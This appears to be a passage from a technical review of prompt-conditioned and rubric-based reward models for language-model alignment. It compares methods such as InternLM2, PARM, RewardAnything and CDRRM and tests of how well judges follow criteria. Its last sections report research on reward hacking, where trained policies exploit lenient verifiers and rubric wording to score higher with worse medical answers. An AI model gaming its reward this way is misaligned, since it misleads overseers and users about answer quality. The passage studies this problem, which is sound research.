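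A prompt-conditioned reward model also doesn't produce a compromise by itself. The question about cleaning products has to be scored under one prompt or another, much as Llama 2's flag sends requests to different scores. The full answer then scores highest under a helpfulness prompt and the refusal under a safety prompt, the same preferences that training on each score alone produced. For the partial answer to score highest, developers need a prompt that describes the balance they want, and probably labels made under that prompt as well.

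Drawing the condition at random has a different effect. The policy doesn't see which condition came up, so it can only maximise the average reward:

average reward = p₁ · r₁(x, y) + p₂ · r₂(x, y) + …,

where each p is the probability of drawing that condition. With helpfulness and safety drawn equally often, this is an equal-weight sum, under which the partial answer scores highest. In SALMON, which draws principles at random, the frequency of a principle therefore acts partly as its weight.

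Because the domains share a network, what the reward model learns about judging mathematics may help it judge code. A shared model also uses less memory than separate ones. Seven reward models with 20 billion parameters, one for each kind of data listed above, would take up 280 gigabytes instead of 40. InternLM2 also needs only one scoring pass per reply, since only one condition applies.

A single output layer and a single penalty also give all domains the same range of scores, while separately trained models may have different ranges. But a 3 under a poetry prompt isn't necessarily as good as a 3 under a safety prompt. The loss compares replies only under the same condition, so the reward model never learns how scores under different conditions compare.

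Finally, a text-conditioned model accepts criteria that its developers didn't train it on. A separate safety model can't follow the instruction "prefer the shorter reply". InternLM2 used its prompts for known domains, so its results are little evidence of how well a model applies new criteria.

Users cannot choose among the reward model's conditions, because the finished InternLM2 policy has learned one way of answering each request and runs without the reward model. A user who pasted in the safety prompt would be giving the policy an ordinary instruction, which it might not follow. The critic did not see the reward model's prompt during training either, and it could predict rewards only because the request reveals which domain it belongs to. To let users choose, developers would have to show the condition to the policy during training or keep the reward model running while the policy generates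 its response.

### Does sharing one model cost accuracy?

Cai and colleagues write that system prompts let one reward model handle conflicting preferences "without sacrificing accuracy". They give no evidence for this where they describe the method, but later in their report they test the prompts by training a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the same data mixture with and without them.

| Test data | Accuracy without prompts (%) | Accuracy with prompts (%) |
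|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness, first set | 73.3 | 75.1 |
| Anthropic helpfulness, later set | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 72.5 | 73.2 |
| Summaries | 68.3 | 75.4 |
| Reddit replies | 69.2 | 75.8 |
| Steps in mathematical solutions | 72.1 | 77.2 |

The prompts improved accuracy on every test, which is good evidence that conditioning works better than pooling. But accuracy rose by only 0.7 to 2.5 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, the objectives that conflict most clearly, compared with five to seven points on the other tests. This may be because the harmful requests in Anthropic's data already make it clear which criterion applies. That explanation is incomplete, because a reward model should also be able to recognise a summarisation task without a prompt.

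The report has no third arm with a separate reward model for each domain, trained only on that domain's data, so it can't show that using a single reward model had no downside. Reinforcement learning raised the 20-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, from 8.0% to 21.8%, but lowered its score for following exact instructions from 48.7 to 42.2. Both changes reflect the whole procedure, so they don't isolate the effect of that choice.

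There appears to be no published test that compares a text-conditioned reward model for language with separate reward models of the same size, trained on the same preference pairs. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) compared a reward model trained on several mixed datasets with the best reward model for each dataset, but the mixed model took no condition as input.

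### The nearest comparisons

The closest test with language models uses numbers as the condition. It concerns reward models that guide a frozen language model while it writes. Such a reward model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system combines these with the language model's own probabilities. An existing method called GenARM trains one of these reward models for each objective and combines them as

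next-token probability ∝ base probability × (q₁)^(α₁/β) × (q₂)^(α₂/β),

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities from the two reward models, α₁ and α₂ are the user's weights, and β sets how strongly the reward models steer. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, replaced them with one reward model whose parameters change with the weights. At each training step they drew a random set of weights and minimised the weighted sum of the losses on each objective's labels. Users of this system do get a switch, because the reward model stays in use.

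The table compares the two methods on hypervolume and average weighted score. Hypervolume is the size of the region of scores that at least one setting of the weights equals or beats. The average weighted score is the replies' average score under the weights the user asked for. Higher is better for both.

| Task | Hypervolume, separate | Hypervolume, one model | Weighted score, separate | Weighted score, one model |
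|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, 7-billion-parameter policy | 99.3 | 113.4 | 0.80 | 2.59 |
| The same, 65-billion-parameter policy | 114.8 | 121.7 | 1.81 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour | 44.4 | 82.1 | 0.93 | 1.42 |

The single model outperformed the separate models throughout. On the task with three objectives, it had a third as many trainable parameters and took 39 seconds to produce 512 tokens, while the separate models took 48. The comparison on the first task was unfair because the single model trained for two passes through the data and the separate models for only one. The gap in hypervolume was largest on the humour task, where both approaches trained for the same number of passes.

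A more important difference is that Lin and colleagues trained their model on mixtures of objectives, whereas the separate models were combined only at generation time. The advantage could come from training on the tradeoffs rather than from sharing a network. The test also evaluates the generated text, so it doesn't show which reward model predicts preferences more accurately.

*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to conditioning on text. They convert a short description of each objective into a vector, average the vectors using the user's weights, and use the result to rescale and shift features that all objectives share. They argue that PARM's separate parameters for each objective let features from different objectives become entangled. On the first task, UniARM improved hypervolume by 18.5% and the weighted score by 30.2% over PARM. However, UniARM also added a loss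 on overall labels that combine the objectives, so the new conditioning may not explain all of the improvement.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, trained an image generation model conditioned on whether an image wins, loses or ties on each of five criteria. For comparison, they trained a specialist for each criterion with equal data and the same architecture and settings. The method is a form of DPO, so the image model also serves as its own reward model.

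When the team steered the conditioned model towards a single criterion, it beat the original image model about as often as the specialists did on two of the four automatic measures, and much more often than they did on the other two.

| Criterion | Specialist's win rate (%) | Conditioned model's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | 88.1 | 95.8 |
| Match with the prompt (CLIP) | 49.3 | 59.0 |
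| Overall quality (HPSv2) | 88.0 | 85.6 |
| Predicted human preference (PickScore) | 80.7 | 78.1 |

The conditioned model correctly identified which image people had chosen 58.7% of the time and the specialist 57.8%, which is practically a tie. Training one model required randomly hiding some criteria, because aesthetics was easier to learn than the match with the prompt and tended to be learned at its expense. Without this step, the win rate for matching the prompt fell from 57.6% to 49.2%.

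These studies make it plausible that one conditioned model can match separate ones, but none of them tested a reward model that reads a criterion such as "prefer the safer reply" in its prompt and scores finished text.

### RewardAnything and arbitrary principles

InternLM2's prompts represent domains that its developers knew in advance. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) aimed for a reward model that could apply principles it had never seen. Their 8-billion-parameter model, built on Qwen3-8B, reads a principle, a request and a list of replies, writes out its reasoning, then scores every reply from 1 to 5 and ranks them. Scoring the whole list together is faster than comparing replies in pairs, which would take 45 comparisons for ten replies.

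The team wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 of them for training. Four large language models scored and ranked the replies under each principle. An algorithm then looked for the longest ranking in which the order of every pair was supported by enough of the models (for example, three). This produced about 4,000 training examples, equivalent to 173,000 preference pairs.

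Training used GRPO, with the reward model as the policy. The model sampled several evaluations of the same list of replies. Each evaluation's reward was weighted 15% on format and 85% on agreement with the consensus. The reward penalized confusing an excellent reply with a poor one more than swapping two similar replies.

The remaining 50 principles went into RABench, a benchmark that takes its requests from RewardBench. It has 1,002 rankings, which contain 31,806 pairs. Two people checked each ranking, and the team kept only those both accepted. The table shows how often each model ordered a pair correctly.

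| Model | Accuracy on RABench (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5 |
| RewardAnything | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8 |
| FsfairX, a conventional reward model | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 71.3 |
| Skywork-Reward | 63.0 |

RewardAnything gained more than ten points over its starting model and came close to GPT-4.1. However, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were three of the four judges used to produce the benchmark's answers. A similar procedure with language-model judges labelled RewardAnything's training data, so part of its score may reflect preferences the judges share. FsfairX reached 71.4% without training in following principles, so a model can score fairly well on this benchmark by judging general quality.

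The team also retrained the model with parts of the method removed. Without principles in training and testing, accuracy fell to 67.4%. Training on the same data by imitation instead of reinforcement learning gave 62.3%, which is worse than no training. Skipping the written reasoning at test time lowered accuracy by eight points. That reasoning also adds computation during policy training, because the reward model has to generate text for every group of replies, while a conventional one reads each reply and outputs a number.

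#### Stating the priority

The RM-Bench benchmark includes hard pairs, in which the correct reply is concise and the wrong one is longer and better formatted. Yu and colleagues gave all the models a principle that put accuracy above length and style. RewardAnything ranked 84.4% of the hard pairs correctly, compared with 52.6% for Skywork-Reward.

They then varied the principle. With "focus solely on correctness", the score on the hard pairs was 82.5%, and with length only as a tie-breaker it was 81.6%. Accuracy dropped sharply when the principle gave length and correctness equal importance. A short correct reply and a long wrong one each satisfy half of that principle, so a reward model that followed it faithfully would score them as tied and often disagree with the benchmark. This is a simpler explanation than Yu and colleagues' suggestion that unclear priorities confuse the reward model.

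Listing several goals in the prompt without saying how to apply them sometimes worked less well than asking vaguely for "good responses". Adding rules about which goal comes first worked best.

For the cleaning products, "prefer helpful and safe replies" leaves the tradeoff to the reward model. A more explicit condition would be "Reject any reply that gives quantities or conditions. Among the rest, prefer the more helpful." This is a safety gate written in words. It rules out the full answer and ranks the partial answer above the refusal. It would still select the partial answer if that answer scored h = 0.5 and s = 0.45, where no weighted sum could put it first. However, a reward model may not apply this priority reliably.

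#### Training a policy on one principle

Yu and colleagues also used RewardAnything to train a policy, again starting from Qwen3-8B. They needed 2,000 requests from Safe RLHF's data and one long principle, with no new preference labels. Under the principle, the policy was supposed to refuse harmful requests but not safe ones, and to offer gentle alternatives when it refused. For comparison, they trained a second policy in the same way with Skywork-Reward, which they chose for its high safety score on RM-Bench.

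On XSTest, the policy trained with RewardAnything refused slightly fewer safe requests than the original model or the Skywork version. It still refused most unsafe requests, and more of its refusals were considerate and offered alternatives. GPT-4.1 also judged its writing better on MT-Bench.

The result shows that a written principle can serve as the whole reward for a policy with conflicting goals, but not that conditioning is better than combining separate scores. Skywork-Reward gives one general score that doesn't account for gentle alternatives, so it was bound to be at a disadvantage. A stronger baseline would have been a helpfulness model and a safety model trained on labels that reflected the same principle.

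### Reward models that write their own criteria

RewardAnything needs someone to write its principle, whereas the reward model in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) writes its own. This model, DeepSeek-GRM, has 27 billion parameters. It generates principles, uses them to write critiques, and derives scores from the critiques. It can do this many times in parallel, with different principles each time, and combine the resulting scores by voting. Adding a "meta" reward model improves on plain voting. Taking more samples from the 27-billion-parameter model raised performance more than switching to larger models, of up to 671 billion parameters.

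Voting also involves a hidden tradeoff. Suppose 60% of the samples for the cleaning-products question produce a helpfulness principle, 40% produce a safety principle, and the vote averages the scores. The partial answer then wins with 0.64, against 0.58 for the full answer and 0.42 for the refusal. But the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 come from how often the model generates each principle, not from a developer's choice. Yu and colleagues object to automatic principles for a related reason. People can reasonably rank the same replies in different ways, and a model that picks the criteria itself settles on one ranking.

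*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes conditional and generative reward models as opposites, because a conditional model receives the criteria in its input, while a generative one produces them in its output and can adapt them to the request. The paper criticizes developers for usually training generative reward models only on whether the final verdict was right and expecting sound reasoning to follow. When the model chooses between two replies, a critique that makes no sense still leads to the right verdict half the time by chance.

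A successor, *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, March 2026), tries to base the criteria on evidence. A large language model first analyses the preferred and the rejected reply, quoting the passages that support each judgement. It then condenses the differences into a short rubric, a list of criteria for that request. The team discarded any rubric that did not lead a judge to the known label, and trained a smaller model on 3,000 examples to write rubrics. A second model uses these rubrics to judge the replies.

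Averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 88.3%, compared with 79.0% for DeepSeek-GRM and 76.9% for ArmoRM. Most of the rubrics' benefit didn't require a specially trained judge. At 8 billion parameters, an untrained judge with generated rubrics scored 85.8%, and a trained one 87.0%. The gains were uneven across helpfulness and harmlessness, the two objectives that matter most here. On RMB's helpfulness pairs, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 88.6%, compared with 79.1% for RM-R1, an older rubric-based model with 32 billion parameters. On harmlessness, it scored slightly lower than RM-R1, 80.3% to 80.9%.

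Tailoring the criteria to each request may matter less than these averages suggest. On RM-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter version of CDRRM scored about 86% with a new rubric for every request. RewardAnything, built on the same Qwen model, scored 86.4% with a single handwritten principle, but that principle named exactly what the benchmark rewards.

CDRRM also breaks the equivalence with a router, because its rubric generator takes the replies as input along with the request. The condition becomes c(x, y₁, y₂) instead of c(x), so the criteria for the same question can change with the replies. For the cleaning products, the generator might write a rubric about dangerous detail when comparing the full and partial answers, and one about usefulness when comparing the partial answer and the refusal. The partial answer would win both comparisons. But a generator biased towards the full answer could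 just as easily write a rubric about completeness, and the filter would have kept such a rubric in training whenever it led to the labelled winner.

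## How well reward models follow the criteria they are given

A condition is useful only if the reward model acts on it. Controllability is how reliably a change of condition or weight produces the intended change. Developers can measure it in the reward model, where a new condition should change the scores of the same replies, and in the policy, where it should change the replies themselves. Controllability in the reward model doesn't guarantee it in the policy, because the policy can learn to satisfy a correctly applied rubric with worse answers.

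### Pairs whose ranking reverses

A reward model can do well on some tests of criteria-following without seeing the criteria. On Preference Bench, where every pair comes with a written criterion, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model picked the right reply 89.4% of the time without the criterion and 91.5% of the time with it. Pitis and colleagues therefore built pairs whose ranking depends entirely on the condition. In one example, the request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and one reply covers nutrition and history while the other covers economics. The first is better if the condition asks for nutritional and historical facts, and the second if it asks about the effect on the food industry. Each pair appears once under each condition, so a reward model that ignores the condition gets one of the two right and scores 50%.

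GPT-4 Turbo generated the dataset of more than 20,000 comparisons. In one version the condition is a short criterion, and in the other it is a scenario that explains why the user is asking. In small blind checks, people agreed with 97% of the criterion labels and 95% of the scenario labels. The table shows percentage accuracy with the condition. Without the condition, every model scored close to 50% on the first two tests. The last column shows results on Multifaceted Bench, another team's dataset, which uses a system prompt as the condition.

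| Model | Criterion | Scenario | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| The same, after training on reversals | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |

After training on reversals, the small model outperformed much larger ones. But its 98.5% accuracy was measured on held-out pairs from the same dataset, which the team had designed to be easy to judge once the condition was known. The gain of about 11 points on Multifaceted Bench is a better measure of how well the skill transfers, and the model still misjudges more than a fifth of those pairs.

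### Conditions that models ignored

The same team also attached unusual conditions to ordinary preference pairs. In one, they told the model that the reply should be nonsense and the rating random, so agreement with the original labels should fall to 50%. In the other, they asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor replies higher, so agreement should fall much further.

| Model | Nonsense, Chatbot Arena | Nonsense, Preference Bench | Bad examples, Chatbot Arena | Bad examples, Preference Bench |
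|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 66.7 | 80.8 | 64.8 | 50.5 |
| The same, after training on reversals | 53.5 | 54.2 | 51.8 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 54.3 | 73.8 | 69.8 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 45.2 | 28.9 | 35.2 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.8 | 49.3 | 39.3 | 30.9 |

The small Llama model is the clearest failure. When told to prefer bad replies on Preference Bench, it still chose the good reply 86.5% of the time, almost as often as with no condition (88.3%).

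The nonsense condition is harder to interpret because it combines two instructions, to reward nonsense and to rate at random. A model that followed only the first would score below 50%, as the large Llama model did on Preference Bench, so a score that low does not show that the model ignored the text.

A model that fully followed the bad-examples condition would reverse all the preferences it has without a condition. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 72.0% of the Chatbot Arena labels when it had no condition, so a complete reversal would have lowered its agreement to 28%. Under the bad-examples condition, it agreed with 39.3%. The Mistral model trained on reversals fell from 77.2% to 51.8%, while a complete reversal would have lowered it to about 23%. Learning to choose between two sensible criteria evidently did not teach it to apply a perverse one consistently.

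### Two sources of error

Pitis and colleagues also derived a bound that separates two ways of getting a comparison wrong. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two replies to a request. Each possible condition z has a probability p(z) of being the one the user has in mind, and Δ_z is the difference in value under that condition. If the overall value of a reply is its average over conditions, then

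Δ = Σ p(z) · Δ_z.

A reward model has its own estimates of both quantities, written here as q(z) for the probabilities and D_z for the differences. Its overall estimate is D = Σ q(z) · D_z. Adding and subtracting Σ p(z) · D_z splits the error into two sums:

Δ − D = Σ p(z) · (Δ_z − D_z) + Σ D_z · (p(z) − q(z)).

Since the size of a sum is never larger than the sum of the sizes,

|Δ − D| ≤ Σ p(z) · |Δ_z − D_z| + Σ |D_z| · |p(z) − q(z)|.

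The first term measures the model's scoring error when it is given the condition. The second measures the error from misidentifying the condition, which is larger when the condition makes a large difference to the scores.

For the question about cleaning products, the full answer scores 0.3 higher than the partial answer on helpfulness and 0.6 lower on safety. If half of users want helpfulness and half want safety, the true difference is −0.15, in favour of the partial answer. Suppose a reward model scores both criteria perfectly but weights them as if 80% of users want helpfulness. Its estimate of the difference is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so it ranks the full answer higher. The first term of the bound is zero and the second is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.27, which here equals the actual error.

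When a single condition c is correct and the model assumes another condition d, the bound becomes

|Δ − D| ≤ |Δ_c − D_c| + |D_c − D_d|.

Stating the right condition removes the last term, which is the formal argument for prompt-conditioned reward models. The argument is limited because someone still has to choose the condition. In the extreme case where the condition is "the preferred reply is the first one", judging would be trivial, but choosing the condition would be as hard as the original problem.

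The experiments are consistent with this tradeoff between the two difficulties. The trained model scored 98.5% with a criterion written for the request, 96.2% with a scenario, and 80.3% with one user profile used for every request. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the labels for the profiles, so noisier labels may explain some of the drop to 80.3%. But profiles are easier to obtain, because GPT-4 Turbo could write one from a few of a user's past choices. A profile written from two choices raised the trained model's accuracy from 52.8% to 63.7%, and one written from 32 choices raised it to 76.2%, most of the benefit of the true profile.

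### Finding the relevant lines in a long profile

A long condition raises a further problem because most of it is irrelevant to any one request. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 288 simulated users, made by combining 18 sets of values from answers to the World Values Survey with 16 sets of style preferences, such as warm or cold and wordy or concise. A full profile held about 200 statements about values and four about style. The requests were real questions on subjects such as family and religion, and GPT-4o wrote replies that took different sides in different styles. Crossing users with replies gave 165,888 comparisons.

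The best of six models chose the reply that matched the user just under 75% of the time with the full profile, compared with 42% with no profile. With only the relevant lines, accuracy was above 99%, but this is by design, because the team kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose correctly every time when it saw just those lines. This selection shows that the correct reply can be identified from the relevant lines, but the six tested models, which included the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini, might not all identify it even with a shorter profile, so profile length may not explain the entire 25-point gap.

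Asking GPT-4.1-Mini to reason before answering raised its accuracy by five or six points when the profile included values. In its written reasoning, the model first picked out the relevant statements, for example that the user did not consider God important. Reasoning before answering did not improve accuracy for two of the other models.

Ghate and colleagues then tested conflicts between values and style. One reply expressed the user's values in a style the user disliked, and the other did the opposite. All six models favored the reply in the user's preferred style, by an average margin of 33 percentage points. This preference remained when the profile contained four statements about values and four about style, instead of 200 and four, so the imbalance was not the cause.

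The prompt did not specify which criterion should take priority, so this result doesn't show a failure to follow it. Accuracy improved when the prompt did specify a priority, which agrees with RewardAnything's results. But the result without a stated priority suggests that a condition such as "be warm and avoid dangerous detail" may lead a reward model to give tone more weight than the developer intended, because tone is easy to detect.

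### Scores that hardly depend on the prompt

One possible cause is that most pairs of replies in ordinary reward-model training data appear with only one request, so a reward model can lower its loss by learning which replies look good without checking whether they answer the request. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* using QRM-Llama3-8B, a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model. When they replaced the requests in its training data with other requests from the same data, the score gaps between the chosen and rejected replies still centred on their original values.

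Some of this is reasonable, since a garbled reply is worse whatever the user asked. But if two replies are both off topic, a large gap between their scores is hard to justify.

To measure the effect, Mao and colleagues split each gap into a part that depends on the request and a part that doesn't:

gap(x) = related(x) + free.

They choose the prompt-free part so that the remainder, averaged over requests x, favours neither reply:

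average of σ(gap(x) − free) = 1/2.

The left side falls steadily as the prompt-free part rises, so a binary search can find that part without a second reward model. Suppose a pair has a gap of 3 under its own request and gaps of 2 and 1 under two others, and all three requests are equally likely to have produced the replies. The prompt-free part is then 2, so only 1 of the original 3 points depends on the request.

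Their training method updates the reward model mainly on pairs with a small prompt-free gap and returns the others to be used later. On RewardBench, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average from 72% to 82% and its safety score from 67% to 81%. RRM, an earlier method with a similar aim, averaged 77%. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) continues this line of work by adding a separate prompt decoder and testing it on replies that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten in another style without changing the facts.

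In another experiment, which resembles training on reversals, Mao and colleagues took pairs of Reddit replies and added a copy of each pair with the labels swapped and an extra instruction. The instruction was to give the shortest possible response if people had preferred the longer reply, and the longest possible response otherwise. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the original pairs averaged 52.0% on RewardBench. Ordinary training on the mixture lowered this to 46.4%, because the model favoured the originally rejected replies even without the instruction. Training on the same mixture with the new method gave 51.6%.

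So reversed labels alone don't make a reward model use its prompt. Pitis and colleagues had better results with reversals, perhaps because they started from a larger model that already judged replies well, and because their labels didn't follow from anything as simple as length. The evidence on prompt-free scoring is also indirect, because Mao and colleagues swapped users' requests, and a short criterion in a system prompt could be easier or harder to overlook than a request.

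### Newer judges

The models in these tests date from 2023 to 2025. More recent work has mostly examined general language models that judge by a written rubric, which is also how many developers now produce rewards.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated how a judge compares replies on individual attributes, such as clarity or correctness, from how much weight it gives each attribute. The study tested 21 judges, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on about 50,000 pairs of replies. For each pair, every judge gave an overall verdict and answered separate questions about 87 attributes.

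Judges often agreed on how two responses differed but disagreed on which was better. In a comparison of 19 judges, two judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of their attribute comparisons. In one example, all 19 rated a home-workout plan more specific than the other response, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated the other response more insightful, but they split 8 to 11 on which was better.

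The average obscures differences between criteria. When judges disagreed about the winner, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time but on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time. Judges may therefore interpret a condition such as "prefer the more accurate reply" less consistently than "prefer the less harmful reply".

Cao and colleagues then compared two ways of making a judge follow a given standard. For each dataset, they found the six attributes that best predicted its labels. In the first method, they named these attributes in a rubric. In the second, they asked the judge about each attribute separately and combined the answers with fitted weights:

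P(A preferred to B) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₆d₆).

Each d records which reply has more of an attribute, each w is a weight fitted to the training labels, and b is a constant. The table gives each method's percentage agreement with labels held out from both.

| Judge | No rubric | Rubric naming six attributes | Six attributes with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 66.8 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 68.1 | 70.9 |
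| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 | 68.1 | 70.7 |

Naming the criteria helped every judge, and fitting the weights usually helped more. With all 87 attributes, fitted weights raised the average over the 21 judges from 66.48% to 71.97%. The test shows that a judge given only a list of criteria supplies its own weights, which differ from one judge to another. It doesn't show that a rubric with clear priorities would do worse than fitted weights, because the rubrics tested named the attributes without ranking them.

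The second method is close to a multi-head reward model, with questions in place of heads. It keeps the flexibility of written criteria and lets developers set the tradeoff themselves. It requires extra computation, because asking about six attributes in both orders takes 12 calls for each pair.

The wording of the criteria also matters. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked judges whether the recorded actions of AI agents complied with a written safety policy, then changed the policy's text. Some changes made a strict policy lenient. Others only rearranged sentences, swapped synonyms or moved exceptions, and three annotators had certified that these kept the meaning the same. A sound judge should respond only to the changes in meaning.

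The four main judges were small, cheap models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Switching from a strict to a lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe, as intended. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1 percentage points more verdicts than rerunning the identical prompt. Of these rewordings, moving the exceptions changed the most verdicts for three of the four judges.

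Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. Their figures suggest a milder conclusion, since intended changes in judgment were several times more common than unintended ones. The test set also exaggerates instability, because half of the items from its main source were ambiguous, compared with about 10% of that source as a whole. Still, a reward that moves by several percentage points when only the policy's layout changes is a nuisance in training and a problem for anyone comparing safety scores.

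The larger GPT-5.6-sol showed no excess changes when policies were reworded without changing their meaning. About 31% of its changes were on clear cases under equivalent policies, but these may be little more than variation between repeated runs. Stronger judges therefore seem less sensitive to wording.

### Showing the condition to the policy

A controllable reward model doesn't by itself produce a controllable policy. InternLM2's users, for example, could not switch between conditions, because only the reward model had read them. Developers can instead put the condition in the policy's prompt as well. Training then maximises

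average of r(x, y, c), where the policy writes y after reading both x and c.

In the running example, letting the policy see the condition makes a large difference, even with the same reward model. Suppose training draws the helpfulness and safety conditions equally often, with the drift penalty of 0.1 and the even starting policy used earlier. The best policy that cannot see the condition gives the partial answer 69% of the time and each of the others 15%. The best policy that can see it acts under each condition as if trained on that condition's score alone, giving the full answer 95% of the time under the helpfulness condition and refusing 88% of the time under the safety condition.

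A prompt-conditioned reward model can train a policy to behave differently under different criteria only if its scores change with the criteria. Any failure by the reward model to follow its criteria therefore limits what the policy can learn.

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) trains policies to follow safety requirements that the system supplies in ordinary language when the model is in use. In a human evaluation, its method, CoSAlign, scored higher overall than two simpler approaches. One put the requirements in the system prompt with a few worked examples, and the other used a second model to filter finished replies. CoSAlign also worked on requirements that had not appeared in training.

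One of the paper's controls suggests that special training is necessary because skill at following ordinary instructions doesn't extend to all safety instructions. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its built-in safety behaviour, reasoning that a capable model without it might follow whatever safety instructions it was given. The model's MT-Bench score hardly changed, from 9.03 to 8.98, but it followed the safety requirements poorly.

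### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Training also rewards some replies that exploit the wording of the criteria. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk without training a policy. For each criterion, one language model wrote replies meant to score well while violating the criterion's purpose, and another checked whether they did violate it. With the original rubrics, 46.4% of the attempts succeeded.

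The team then revised the criteria, for example by adding clauses about what not to reward or capping the score when something essential was missing. The success rate fell to 36.0%, and agreement between judges barely changed. Roy and colleagues also compared six sources of rubrics, and the one on which judges agreed most was not the hardest to exploit. Agreement between judges is weak evidence that a rubric is safe to train on, since the judges may all accept the same trick.

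Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed this during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions. A language model, which they call the verifier, checked each reply against a rubric for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A panel of three stronger models later checked the same replies against the same rubrics.

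With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. At regular intervals, the team took the criteria that the verifier had just begun to mark as met and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected. In medicine that share grew from 39% to 65% over training, and in science from 63% to 75%. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Both verifiers mistakenly accepted replies that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims that a reply never stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one.

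The policy did not see the rubric during training, but Mahmoud and colleagues later had it write replies with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how much less likely it was to write the same replies without the rubric. This difference should shrink as training succeeds. In all four main runs, it closely tracked the panel's score (correlations between 0.91 and 0.97) and stopped improving at about the same time, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training without a panel of expensive judges.

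A better verifier solved only part of the problem. After medical training with the strong verifier, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's reply on 85.8% of questions when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy's reply on 78.4% when judging without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained replies gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. This is probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out.

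*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to how the criteria are added up. Under a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can earn as many points as the decision to send a patient to hospital, and it is much easier to write. In the paper's medical experiment, training raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which measure whether the reply gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

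The researchers then changed how the criteria were aggregated, without changing the criteria themselves. They grouped related criteria and counted a group's weight only if all of its criteria were met. If the criteria in a group are met independently, the gain from improving on one is proportional to the chance that the others are all met. Suppose two criteria each carry a tenth of the total weight, and the policy gets the hospital decision right 20% of the time. Including the water reminder 100% of the time instead of 50% adds 0.05 to the expected reward under a sum, but only 0.02 if the two criteria are grouped. Once the reminder is always included, getting the hospital decision right 70% of the time instead of 20% adds 0.05 under the sum and 0.10 under grouping.

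Grouping brought the score on the physicians' criteria back up to 34.9. Rewriting each group as a single criterion, with a clause stating what would void it, raised the score to 36.8. Having the judge score the whole unaltered checklist at once did about as well (36.7). Limiting the length of replies hardly helped (27.1), and a stronger drift penalty helped only by stopping the policy from learning.

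Aggregation therefore causes some of the loss, but changing it recovered less than two fifths. It remains plausible that the rest occurs because rubrics leave out much of what makes an answer good. The effect also depends on the subject. In creative writing, training on summed rubrics improved answers on the separate criteria.

Judges without a rubric are not neutral either. In the same study, two of them preferred the untrained policy's medical answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons. On science questions, one preferred the untrained policy in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. Mahmoud and colleagues' reversal is better supported because three judges agreed on its direction, but neither result was checked against human judgments.

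The question about cleaning products shows how both causes can operate together. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth 0.1 each, of which nine require useful content and one forbids quantities and conditions. A full answer that meets the nine but breaks the prohibition is dangerous, yet it scores 0.9. A partial answer that follows the prohibition but omits two of the useful points scores 0.8. The dangerous answer therefore scores higher even if the reward model applies every criterion correctly.

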